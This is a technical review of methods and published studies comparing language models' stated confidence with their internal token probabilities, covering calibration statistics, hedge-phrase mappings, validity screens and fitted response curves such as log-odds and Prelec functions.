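Merdjanovska and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and four classification datasets to compare the method with other ways of asking for confidence. Compute is measured relative to asking for the answer alone.

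| Report | AUROC | ECE | Share of five most common values | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 92% | 1.7 |
| Average over digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1% | 1.7 |
| Mean of four sampled numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 45% | 6.8 |
| Two guesses with probabilities, higher one kept | 0.689 | 0.202 | 93% | 2.3 |

Stated numbers took between 8 and 12 distinct values per dataset, while the digit averages took between 630 and 2,227. The researchers' main measure was the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which is roughly the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are progressively discarded. Digit averaging raised it from 0.713 to 0.736. The finer values also helped with setting thresholds. Reaching 98% accuracy on film-review sentiment required discarding 39.7% of the answers with the stated number, but only 28.1% with the digit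 average.

Digit averaging raised AUROC by less than one point, so most of the added resolution did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Asking for two guesses improved AUROC and ECE more, even though the confidences it produced were as coarse as those from asking for a single number. Digit averaging also changes c from the number a user sees to the mean of the numbers the model might have written, so a study should keep both. The method also requires access to token probabilities.

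### Giving a phrase a number

A phrase such as "very likely" must be converted to a number before it can be compared with p. One option is to use the value people give it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of 115 phrases from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. The table puts "impossible" at 0, "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. When an answer contains several phrases, they average their values.

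With this table, the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.41, so wrong answers tended to carry the more confident phrases. The values people assign to phrases are the natural choice for studying how a reader would interpret an answer, but they are less suited to studying what a phrase indicates about the model. People also don't fully agree on these values. The best-known example is "possible", which some people place near 0 and others near 50%.

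Researchers can also ask the model what number a phrase stands for. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 phrases into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but gave most of them higher values. "Possible" averaged about 51, compared with 37 for people.

The researchers also tested whether each model converted consistently between numbers and phrases. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, then asked in a new conversation what number the phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and a model that used k evenly spaced values perfectly would have an error of 25/k. GPT-5.5 returned 15 distinct values and had an error of 4.5, compared with a minimum of 1.7 for that many values.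 Mistral-7B had an error of 27.0, which the researchers could not distinguish from a random pairing of inputs and outputs. Three other models also did worse than always answering 50.

The models interpreted each phrase in isolation, so even a consistent interpretation may not carry over to real answers. Belem and colleagues, cited by Petridis and colleagues, found that models give the same phrase a higher number when it accompanies a statement the models treat as true.

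Duan and colleagues' own method, VOCAL, fits the values to outcomes instead. It gives each phrase i an adjustable value v_i, takes the mean value v̄ over the phrases in an answer, and minimises

−Σ [z ln v̄ + (1 − z) ln(1 − v̄)] + γ Σ_ij W_ij (v_i − v_j)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every answer contained one phrase and γ were zero, the best value for each phrase would be its share of correct answers. A phrase that appeared in 40 answers, 30 of them correct, would get 0.75. The γ term pulls similar phrases towards each other, which steadies the values of rare ones. However, the researchers measure similarity by shared three-part sequences. If these are sequences of letters, "likely" and "unlikely" count as similar despite their opposite meanings.

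VOCAL learned from 300 questions per dataset and raised GPT-4o's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.41 to about 0.6. In five of six comparisons, it also beat two scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

The individual values warrant more caution because they may have been rescaled. For GPT-4o on science questions, Duan and colleagues list 0.677 for "almost certain", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely", against human values of 0.920, 0.853 and 0.655. Every fitted value in their list is a multiple of 1/31, and the values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Rescaling two-decimal values that spanned 0.31 to run from 0 to 1 would produce this pattern. If that happened, the 0.000 means only that "likely" had the lowest value on the list, not that GPT-4o was never right when it used the word, and the gaps from the human values mean little. The order of the phrases and the AUROCs would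 still hold.

Fitting a phrase's numerical value to outcomes also changes what the comparison between c and p tests. The fitted value estimates the accuracy of answers given with that phrase, so comparing it with p mostly tests whether p is calibrated among those answers. It is safer to leave the phrases as ordered categories when modeling how p becomes c.

### Whether a model uses its hedges consistently

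A model could use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. The researchers prompted each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers and calculated the share that did not contradict it. They then assigned each hedge the average internal confidence of the sentences containing it, and calculated the same average for sentences with no hedge.

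These averages predicted the internal confidence of new sentences from the same dataset with a mean absolute error of 0.08 to 0.16. Every model's error was higher on other datasets, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Some of the error within a dataset is ordinary variation between sentences, but the increase suggests that the same hedge corresponds to different levels of confidence in different tasks.

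The order of the hedges appeared steadier, with a rank correlation between datasets of 0.68 or higher for most models. Much of this correlation came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although it stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. Whether a model hedges is therefore a more dependable indicator than which hedge it chooses, and a study that covers several tasks should estimate what each phrase means separately for each task.

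### Screening reports that barely vary

Stated confidence sometimes barely varies from question to question. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Cacioli asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence as a percentage, using greedy decoding. On average, 91.7% of the readable reports were 95 or higher, and two models never reported less than 50. Psychologists check for a similar problem before interpreting personality questionnaires, because some people answer "true" to every item. Cacioli adapted those checks for language models.

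The screen divides reports into high and low confidence and calculates two rates. L is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, and Fp is the share of correct answers given with low confidence. Their contrast,

RBS = Fp − (1 − L),

is positive when low confidence is more common on correct answers than on wrong ones. The current version of the screen classifies a set of reports as Invalid if L is at least 0.95, Fp is at least 0.50 or RBS is above zero, provided that a confidence interval supports the finding. It classifies the set as Valid only if none of these flags applies and the whole interval for RBS lies below zero. Most other cases are Indeterminate.

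Cacioli applied this version to the 20 models that chose whether to keep or withdraw their answers to 452 two-option questions. Fifteen models were Valid, four were Indeterminate, and DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its correct answers, was Invalid. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers (L = 0.96) but was only Indeterminate, because 27 errors are too few to rule out a lower rate. Confirming that a model is confident about everything takes at least 35 errors if it keeps all of them, and 139 if L is exactly 0.95. An accurate model makes that many errors only on a very long test. When Cacioli screened random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

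For numerical reports, a model's classification also depends on the threshold between high and low confidence. Cacioli screened 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. A threshold of 50 made 24 of them Invalid, since almost every report was above it, while a threshold between 90 and 95 made 28 or 29 Valid. A model can also be Valid when its raw reports separate correct from incorrect answers barely better than chance, as Gemma 3 12B was at a threshold of 95 (AUROC 0.505).

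The seven small models show the same dependence. All were classed as Invalid, but Cacioli divided their reports at 50 and used an older version of the screen, which automatically rejected any set with more than 95% of reports on one side. Their AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.683, so the few lower reports carried some information. Switching to ten verbal classes did not help, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the models, perhaps because the prompt asked them to rate "the answer above" without asking for an answer.

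In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), Cacioli accepts the objection that "keep" and "withdraw" are trained behaviours rather than self-reports, but replies that the screen tests only whether these responses carry information about correctness. The paper also reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was strongly inversely related to correctness, with a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right. Cacioli later traced this result to 71 questions that the model had declined to answer. The software had recorded these refusals as confident answers, and the grader had marked them wrong. Cacioli also withdrew a claim that the screen predicts how well confidence works for deciding when to abstain, because the test of that claim had used the same questions and responses as the screen. The revised rules have not yet been tested on new data.

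The screen also adds no new statistics, as Cacioli acknowledges. Its Valid verdict requires a significant association between confidence and correctness, which researchers could test directly. The screen is useful for showing why a signal fails. If a model keeps every answer, researchers need a different prompt or more errors to analyze, and if it withdraws every answer, they need a different threshold.

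Passing the screen is neither necessary nor sufficient for a study of c and p. A model that reported p exactly would fail if its p were unrelated to accuracy, and the four-group example shows that c can predict correctness even when it is independent of p. The fitting first requires variation in c. The number of distinct values and the share of the most common one show whether c varies, so there is no need to divide it into high and low.

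### The data table

The statistical models in the later sections need one row per confidence report. In this invented example, the experimenter held each answer fixed and sampled the stated confidence three times.

| Item | Repeat | Answer | p | c | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | D | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0 |
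| 2 | 2 | D | 0.55 | missing | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | D | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0 |

Within an item, only c changes, so the rows show how much c varies at a fixed p. Greedy decoding would give only one row per item, which can't show that variation. If the software samples a new answer each time, every row needs its own p and correctness mark. Whether or not the answer is resampled, the six rows cover only two questions, and an analysis that treats them as six independent observations will overstate its precision.

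Researchers should record a confidence report as missing if their software cannot read it. In Cacioli's MMLU data, the software entered 50 whenever it could not find a number, which produced 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 confidence values. Keeping the model's raw text with the table lets researchers find such errors. It also helps to store the prompt, scale, temperature and, where available, the digit probabilities.

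## How closely the two agree in published comparisons

Before fitting a model of how internal probability (p) becomes stated confidence (c), an experimenter should plot c against p, check how much c varies within narrow bands of p, and compute their rank correlation and the average distance between them. Most published studies report only a correlation, which can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the language model.

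### What to inspect before fitting

In this invented example, an experimenter has sorted 200 questions into bands of p.

| Band of p | Questions | Mean c | Middle half of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.65 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 0.65–0.80 | 40 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.90 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.95 |

From the lowest band to the highest, p rises by almost 0.4 but mean c rises by only 0.08, so stated confidence responds only weakly to p. In the lowest band, the middle half of the reports spans 0.10, more than the whole rise in mean c, so stated confidence also varies for reasons other than p. Either a weak response or wide scatter can lower a correlation, and only the plot and the bands show which is present.

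If the experimenter sampled c several times for each answer, some of the scatter in a band comes from c varying between samples for the same answer. The rest comes from differences between questions with similar p, and more sampling won't remove it.

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each value of p and c with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it doesn't require a linear relationship. Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves, so converting p to log odds can change it but not Spearman's. The average distance is the mean of |c − p|, and it is the only one of these statistics affected by a constant offset between c and p.

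### Small distances and misleading correlations

Suppose p is 0.90, 0.94 or 0.98, c is 0.90 or 0.95, and all six pairings are equally common. The average distance is only 0.035, but the correlation is zero. The squared distance shows why the two statistics can disagree:

mean (c − p)² = (mean c − mean p)² + s_c² + s_p² − 2 r s_c s_p

where s_c and s_p are the standard deviations of c and p, and r is their Pearson correlation. When both means are high and both standard deviations are small, every term is small whatever the value of r.

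Pooling datasets can create a correlation that is absent within each one. Suppose mean p is 0.90 and mean c is 0.95 on an easy test, and that they are 0.60 and 0.80 on a hard one. Within each test, p and c are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the tests are equally long, the pooled correlation is 0.79. It comes entirely from the difference between the tests, so it doesn't help decide which answers on one test to trust.

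A narrow range of p has the opposite effect. If c rises by 0.5 for each unit of p and has random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation is 0.71 when p has a standard deviation of 0.20. It drops to 0.20 when the standard deviation of p is 0.04, although the relationship between p and c hasn't changed.

Averaging over groups of questions before correlating can make agreement look stronger, because it removes the scatter between questions. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four models answer factual questions and add "certain" or "uncertain". For ChatGPT on a set of Google search questions, the Spearman correlation between this label and the length-normalised likelihood was 0.22. The researchers then sorted the questions by likelihood, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated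 the bin averages, which gave 0.95. Averaging alone would produce about the same rise. If the relationship is linear, with a correlation of 0.22 and 250 questions per bin, the bin averages should correlate at about 0.96. The binned figure is therefore evidence of a trend but doesn't show that the trend is strong.

Tied reports also limit how high a rank correlation can be. If a model reports "uncertain" on a share q of the questions and "certain" on the rest, the Spearman correlation between its reports and a continuous p can't exceed √(3q(1 − q)), which is 0.87 when q is 0.5. Llama 2 reported "uncertain" on 19% of the search questions, so its limit was 0.68, and its actual correlation was 0.24. Dividing 0.24 by 0.68 gives 0.35, so a randomly chosen "certain" answer had a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen "uncertain" one about 68% of the time.

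Ties also invalidate the textbook formula for Spearman's correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a question's two ranks and n is the number of questions. If c is the same on every question, so that every report gets the average rank, the formula gives 0.5, although a constant can't correlate with anything. Kumar and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both print this formula, but their results don't seem to come from it. Ni and colleagues' Kendall correlations, a second rank measure, are about 0.82 times their Spearman correlations, the ratio that tie-corrected versions give for a two-valued report. Kumar and colleagues found several correlations near zero, whereas the formula pushes correlations towards 0.5 when many reports are tied.

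### Thirty open models

The broadest comparison so far is by Zhang and colleagues, who tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with at most 200 questions per task. The models chose a lettered option and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The internal probability was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. The correlation between stated confidence and internal probability across questions averaged only 0.135.

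When the researchers instead averaged p and c within each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Much of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, tended to have higher averages of both than base models. The correlation was 0.26 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models.

| Mean across paired settings | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
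|---|---|---|
| Correlation between c and p | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between c and p | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of c | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The difference in correlation is not quite significant at the 5% level, but the other two differences are. Instruction tuning was therefore associated with less accurate confidence levels and no clear change in how well c followed p. Newer models did not always have a higher average correlation, which rose from 0.057 in Llama 3 to 0.126 in Llama 3.1 but fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3. On one task, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model's reports fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3.

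Zhang and colleagues also report that c and p are more closely associated on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. Across the eight tasks, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.84 to 1.56. It excludes zero only without Ruin Names, a task about spotting humorous misspellings of famous names. On that task, accuracy was fairly low but c and p correlated well, perhaps because both depended on how familiar the spelling looked.

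The tone of the prompt affected stated confidence more than it should have. In tests with three models, calling earlier answers "totally wrong" raised mean confidence from 8.43 to 8.61 and lowered its correlation with internal probability from 0.27 to 0.15. With praise, the two figures were 8.81 and 0.13, and with an irrelevant remark they were 8.65 and 0.18. Asking the models to report their softmax probabilities had no significant effect on either measure.

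To find out what predicts agreement, the researchers ran regressions on 363 observations with 28 predictors, including the model's family and size, the task, accuracy, and the mean and spread of both c and p. The predictors explained 50% of the variation in correlation, 57% in distance, and 64% in a version of ECE that compares c with p instead of with accuracy.

| Predictor | Effect on correlation | Effect on distance |
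|---|---|---|
| Spread of c | +0.19 | +0.78 |
| Mean of c | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| Mean of p | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.56 |
| Model size | +0.19 | −0.01 (not significant) |

The effects are in standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of the predictor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the distributions of c and p matter more than the identity of the model. This is clearly true for distance, but partly for arithmetic reasons. Squared distance is smallest when the spread of c is r × s_p. With a correlation of 0.135, c should therefore vary only about an eighth as much as p, and any further variation adds distance. The claim is weaker for correlation, since model size had as large an effect as the spread of c. The researchers describe the regressions as descriptive, and they do not show that making a model spread out its reports would bring c closer to p.

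The average of 0.135 may also be slightly too high. The prompts for base models contained two worked examples with confidence scores, and the researchers chose those scores partly because they gave high correlations on three of the eight tasks.

### Translation and degraded photographs

Correlations were also low in machine translation, where the comparison is by token instead of by whole answer. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations by Aya23 and Llama3-70B from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, in which human annotators had marked the errors. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model how confident it was in individual words or tokens, without revealing that the translation was its own. They compared the reports with the probability of each token.

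Of the five ways of asking for confidence, requesting a number from 0 to 1 for each word gave the highest correlations, between 0.09 and 0.18. Requesting a number for each token gave an average correlation of −0.07 for Aya23 and 0.08 for Llama3-70B. All the numbers the models gave were multiples of 0.1.

The way p was measured probably contributed to this result. Synonyms split the probability, as different phrasings of an answer do, so a good word can have a low p. Every token in a word was also assigned that word's confidence. Once a model has written the first part of a long word, the rest is often nearly certain, so p can rise within a word while c stays the same.

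Although c and p were almost unrelated, they were about equally good at finding errors, as in the four-group example. Both had poor F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of flagged tokens that were real errors. For Aya23, word-level numbers and the entropy of the token probabilities both averaged 0.13, against 0.04 for random guessing. For Llama3-70B, verbal categories averaged 0.17 and entropy 0.13.

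The main obstacle to agreement in small vision-language models was that c hardly changed. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 food photographs with four possible labels each, then repeated the test with 18 kinds of degraded image. Mean stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Ferdous measured p as the mean probability of the answer's tokens and does not report its correlation with c, but c varied so little that it could track p only slightly. A second model, SmolVLM, gave a readable number in only one of five pilot attempts.

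On clean photographs, p had an AUROC of 0.92 and c had an AUROC of 0.49, but accuracy was 99%, so both figures depend on a single wrong answer. Four degraded conditions with 7 to 13 errors each are better evidence. In these, AUROCs were 0.91 to 0.96 for p and 0.50 to 0.69 for c. On severely darkened images, where the model made 78 errors, p lost its advantage (0.62, against 0.68 for c).

A small distance between c and p doesn't mean that either is accurate. On these images, accuracy fell to 0.22, while mean c was 0.87 and the published calibration error implies a mean p of about 0.83. The two averages were about 0.04 apart, but both were around 0.6 too high.

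### Overconfidence on hard questions

People are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a preregistered study of 11 models. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were much easier, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

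Tests differ from one another in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, which varies only difficulty. A model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability.

| Allowed error | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
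|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

A straight line through these two points gives c = 0.29 + 0.56 × accuracy. On that line, confidence is too high when accuracy is below about 66% and too low when accuracy is above that. Both errors occur because confidence rises too slowly with accuracy, and neither requires a general tendency toward overconfidence.

The models differed greatly in how much their confidence fell as questions got harder. Michael and colleagues regressed overconfidence on difficulty, which they defined as one minus the highest probability of being correct that any guess could achieve. If a model's guesses are near the best possible, its accuracy falls by one point for each point of difficulty, so a slope of 0 means its confidence falls just as fast and a slope of 1 means its confidence does not fall at all. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku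 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five models marketed as reasoning models.

These results compare c with accuracy, and the study did not measure p on LifeEval. One possible cause is a flat response curve, in which p falls on hard questions but c falls less. Another is that p stays too high and c follows it closely. On Ferdous's darkened images, both p and c stayed high. Telling these causes apart requires measuring p across levels of difficulty.

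Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to regression towards the mean, because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Noise alone can't explain the effect in LifeEval, where the life tables fix the difficulty in advance. Noise that raised confidence as often as it lowered it would cancel out in the average for each allowed error. The average must be pulled towards the middle, either because the ends of the scale cut off some of the noise or because the models stay close to a habitual level of confidence. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) points towards the second explanation. The confidence of the models it tested was less sensitive to difficulty than people's, and telling the models to adopt a persona changed their confidence considerably but their accuracy very little.

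### What depends on the measure of p

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues introduced the term "confidence–probability alignment" for the correlation between a model's stated confidence (c) and its internal probability (p). Their study and later ones measure both quantities in different ways.

| Study | Models | Measure of p | Form of c | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Option probability | Six categories | 0.35 to 0.47 |
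| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-3, Zephyr-7B, Phi-2 | Option probability | Six categories | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Ni and colleagues | Four models, up to GPT-3.5 | Length-normalised likelihood | Certain or uncertain | 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Zhang and colleagues, classification | 30 open models | Option probability | 0–10 | 0.135 on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, trivia | Ten instruction-tuned models | Semantic entropy, sign reversed | 0–10, mean of five answers | 0.15 to 0.59 |
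| Marashian and colleagues | Aya23, Llama3-70B | Token probability | 0–1 for each word | 0.09 to 0.18 |

Across these studies, the correlation for individual questions or words is usually positive but rarely above 0.5. It also varies widely between models and tasks, so results for one model don't reliably apply to another. The two measures agree much more closely when averaged over many questions.

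The size of the correlation, and sometimes its sign, depends on how p is measured. With Qwen2.5-14B, Zhang and colleagues compared option probability with the entropy over the options, reversing the sign of entropy so that higher values meant more certainty. Option probability correlated positively with c in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt, but entropy did so in only five. On one paraphrasing task, the correlation was 0.58 for option probability and −0.36 for entropy. These differences may not come from the measure of p alone, because for entropy the researchers also replaced c with the model's average confidence in all the options, which breaks the alignment rule.

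Whether c is higher or lower than p also varies. Kim and Kang found that mean c exceeded the mean token score in the prompt that produced the answer. Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. Most of their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, which pushes the final answer's token probability towards 1.

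*Oops, Wait* (2026) compared reasoning models' self-reported confidence with a different internal measure: the total probability of discourse words associated with correct reasoning, minus the total for words associated with incorrect reasoning. The two correlated strongly in every model tested. This measure describes the course of the reasoning rather than the probability of the final answer, so the result doesn't contradict the weak correlations in the other studies.

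## Response curves from internal probability to stated confidence

A response curve gives the expected stated confidence (c) at each internal probability (p). Its parameters measure features of the relationship, such as how far c lies above p overall and how much c rises as p rises. Psychologists and economists devised most of these curves to describe how people distort probabilities. A search found no studies that had fitted one of them to a language model's p and c, so how well they describe language models is an open question.

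| Curve | Formula | Parameters | Data it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | c = p | None | A consistent gap between c and p |
| Linear in log odds | logit(c) = a + b · logit(p) | Level a, slope b | Reports piled up on a few values |
| Prelec | c = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) | Level β, curvature α | Reports piled up on a few values |
| Ordered thresholds | P(report above category k) = logistic(b · logit(p) − t_k) | Slope b, one threshold t_k per boundary | A category that is common at low and high p but rare in between |
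| Graded report with a default | d with probability w, otherwise f(p) | Default d, share w, and the parameters of f | Pile-ups at several values, unless f has them |

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns log odds back into a probability. All five curves take only p as input, so if c also contains information that p lacks, as in the four-group example, the resulting differences can only appear as random scatter around the curves.

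### Linear in log odds

The identity is the baseline, in which the model reports p exactly. The log-odds curve adds two parameters to it:

logit(c) = a + b · logit(p)

Since logit(0.5) is zero, the intercept, a, determines the stated confidence at p = 0.5. The slope, b, is the change in the log odds of c per unit change in the log odds of p. With a = 0 and b = 1, stated confidence equals internal probability. A slope between 0 and 1 compresses differences in p, a slope above 1 exaggerates them, and a slope of 0 gives every answer the same confidence.

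Take a = 1.5 and b = 0.4.

| p | logit(p) | 1.5 + 0.4 · logit(p) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.10 | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.34 | 0.97 |

The curve crosses the identity line where the log odds equal a / (1 − b) = 2.5, which is p = 0.924. The model overstates p below that point and slightly understates it above. These parameters roughly match the invented bands of p in the previous section. At the midpoints of the four bands, the curve gives 0.83, 0.87, 0.90 and 0.94, compared with band averages of 0.84, 0.87, 0.89 and 0.92.

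*Ubiquitous Log Odds* (Zhang and Maloney, 2012) brought the formula into wide use in psychology by applying it to distortions of probability and frequency in many kinds of task. *The Bounded Rationality of Probability Distortion* (Zhang, Ren and Maloney, 2019) reports that the formula fitted 20 datasets from 12 studies well, including one in which people estimated how often each letter occurs in written English. Most people, though not all, have slopes below 1 in such tasks. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people reported relative frequencies from a series of displays. Most overestimated small values and underestimated large ones, but a few did the opposite.

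Zhang, Ren and Maloney caution that these fits are empirical regularities that no theory explains. They also note that the same people had different curves in different conditions, even when trials from those conditions were mixed in random order. There is no reason to expect a language model's a and b to be more stable, so a fitted pair describes only one model with one prompt, one kind of question and one measure of p.

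Zhang and Maloney write the curve with a slope, γ, and a crossing point, p₀:

logit(c) = γ · logit(p) + (1 − γ) · logit(p₀)

This formula gives the same line, with b = γ and a = (1 − γ) · logit(p₀), except when γ is 1. Then p₀ drops out and the formula becomes the identity, so it can't describe a model that adds a constant to its log odds. The crossing point p₀ is also unstable when the slope is near 1. If a is 0.3, changing b from 0.95 to 1.05 moves the crossing from 0.998 to 0.002, although c barely changes over most of the range. For language models, a and b are therefore safer to report than γ and p₀.

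Zhang, Ren and Maloney later replaced the straight line with a bounded log-odds model, which limits the range of log odds that a person can represent. They found that it described individual participants better than earlier models did. A simplified version keeps only the upper bound and replaces any log odds above it with the bound itself. If the bound is 3 (p = 0.95), the worked curve levels off at c = 0.94. This would fit a language model that never states more than about 95% confidence. They based the bound on the limited range in which the brain represents probability, which is no reason to expect one in a language model.

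### Reading the curve backwards

Someone who knows a and b but sees only c can solve for p:

logit(p) = (logit(c) − a) / b

With the same parameters, a stated confidence of 90 implies p = 0.85, and 95 implies p = 0.97. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any error in the log odds of c by 2.5, so rounding c makes the inferred p much less accurate. If the model rounds its confidence to the nearest multiple of five, each stated value corresponds to a range of p.

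| Stated confidence | Range of p |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0.21–0.34 |
| 80 | 0.34–0.53 |
| 85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| 90 | 0.75–0.93 |
| 95 | 0.93–0.996 |
| 100 | above 0.996 |

For a stated 95, the implied chance of error ranges from 0.4% to 7%. Access to the digit probabilities can recover some of this difference. In the earlier example of Merdjanovska and colleagues' digit-averaging method, two stated 95s had averages of 94.3 and 91.0. If the curve describes those averages, they imply p = 0.96 and p = 0.88.

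Inverting the curve also assumes that c depends only on p and rounding. When c varies for other reasons, an extreme report partly reflects them, and the inverted curve gives too extreme an estimate of p. Suppose the log odds of p and c are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the log odds of p have a mean of 2, and the worked curve gives the average log odds of c at each p. The best prediction of logit(p) from logit(c) then has a slope of r² / b = 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625, a quarter of the 2.5 used above. A stated 95 predicts p = 0.92 instead of 0.97, and a stated 80 predicts 0.81 instead of 0.43. Since published correlations between c and p are rarely above 0.5, it is better to estimate p from c by fitting p as a function of c directly.

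### The floor set by chance

In multiple choice, p has a lower limit when it is the top option's share of the options' total probability, as in Kumar and colleagues' method. The shares of K options average 1/K, and the largest can't be below the average, so p is at least 0.50 with two options, 0.25 with four and 0.20 with five. This limit holds only if the model gives its most probable answer. If the software draws the answer at random, the chosen option can have a much smaller share.

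On two-option questions, p can't fall below 0.5, so a model that follows the worked curve never states less than 82%. The curve would give lower values at lower p, so this minimum doesn't necessarily mean that the model avoids expressing doubt. Questions with K options provide no data below p = 1/K, so a fit that extends to p = 0.05 is extrapolating.

Pooling tests with different numbers of options creates another problem, because p = 0.50 is a pure guess between two options but a clear preference among five. Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison of 30 open models, had to deal with the same problem for accuracy. They used

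normalised accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On the log-odds scale, guessing lies at −ln(K − 1), so adding ln(K − 1) to logit(p) moves it to zero for every K. If stated confidence depends on how far p is above chance, the same p should come with a higher c when there are more options. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.4 applied to the shifted log odds, p = 0.50 gives c = 0.82 with two options and 0.89 with five. If c depends on p alone, both give 0.82. Estimating a separate a for each number of options would show which is closer to the truth.

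### Prelec's function

Economists use a different curve for gambles, where people often choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived this one from axioms:

c = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

In the original, the output is the weight a probability receives in a choice, not a reported confidence. The curve crosses the identity at 1/e (about 0.37) for every α, close to where empirical estimates put the crossing for gambles. Above that point, c is always less than p. With α = 0.5, for example, p = 0.90 gives c = 0.72. This version therefore can't describe a model that states 82% when p is 0.50.

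In Prelec's two-parameter version, c = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), a β below 1 raises the whole curve. With α = 0.44 and β = 0.24, it stays within 0.015 of the worked log-odds curve from p = 0.25 to p = 0.99, so the two would be hard to tell apart from confidence reported in multiples of 5%. They separate only at very low probabilities, which a model's chosen answer seldom has. At p = 0.01, Prelec's function gives 0.63 and the log-odds curve gives 0.42. Nardon and Pianca (2015), in *Probability weighting functions*, plot another pair of these curves that are almost identical from 0 to 1, and remark that attempts to find the form that best fits human choices have had ambiguous results.

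The difference in fit is so small that the log-odds curve is preferable for its convenience. With two options, the answer-logit difference can be used directly in the formula, and a and b have simple meanings. Prelec's function is also a straight line, but only on the less familiar scale −ln(−ln p). Other curves from the same literature suit language models less well. For instance, Nardon and Pianca report that Tversky and Kahneman's one-parameter function decreases over part of its range when its parameter is below 0.278. The function therefore can't represent strong compression, which is common in language models.

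### Ordered thresholds

A smooth curve predicts values such as 0.87 that a model may never report. If a model uses only 90, 95 and 100, or only phrases, an experimenter can treat the reports as ordered categories and model the boundaries between them:

P(report above category k) = logistic(b · logit(p) − t_k)

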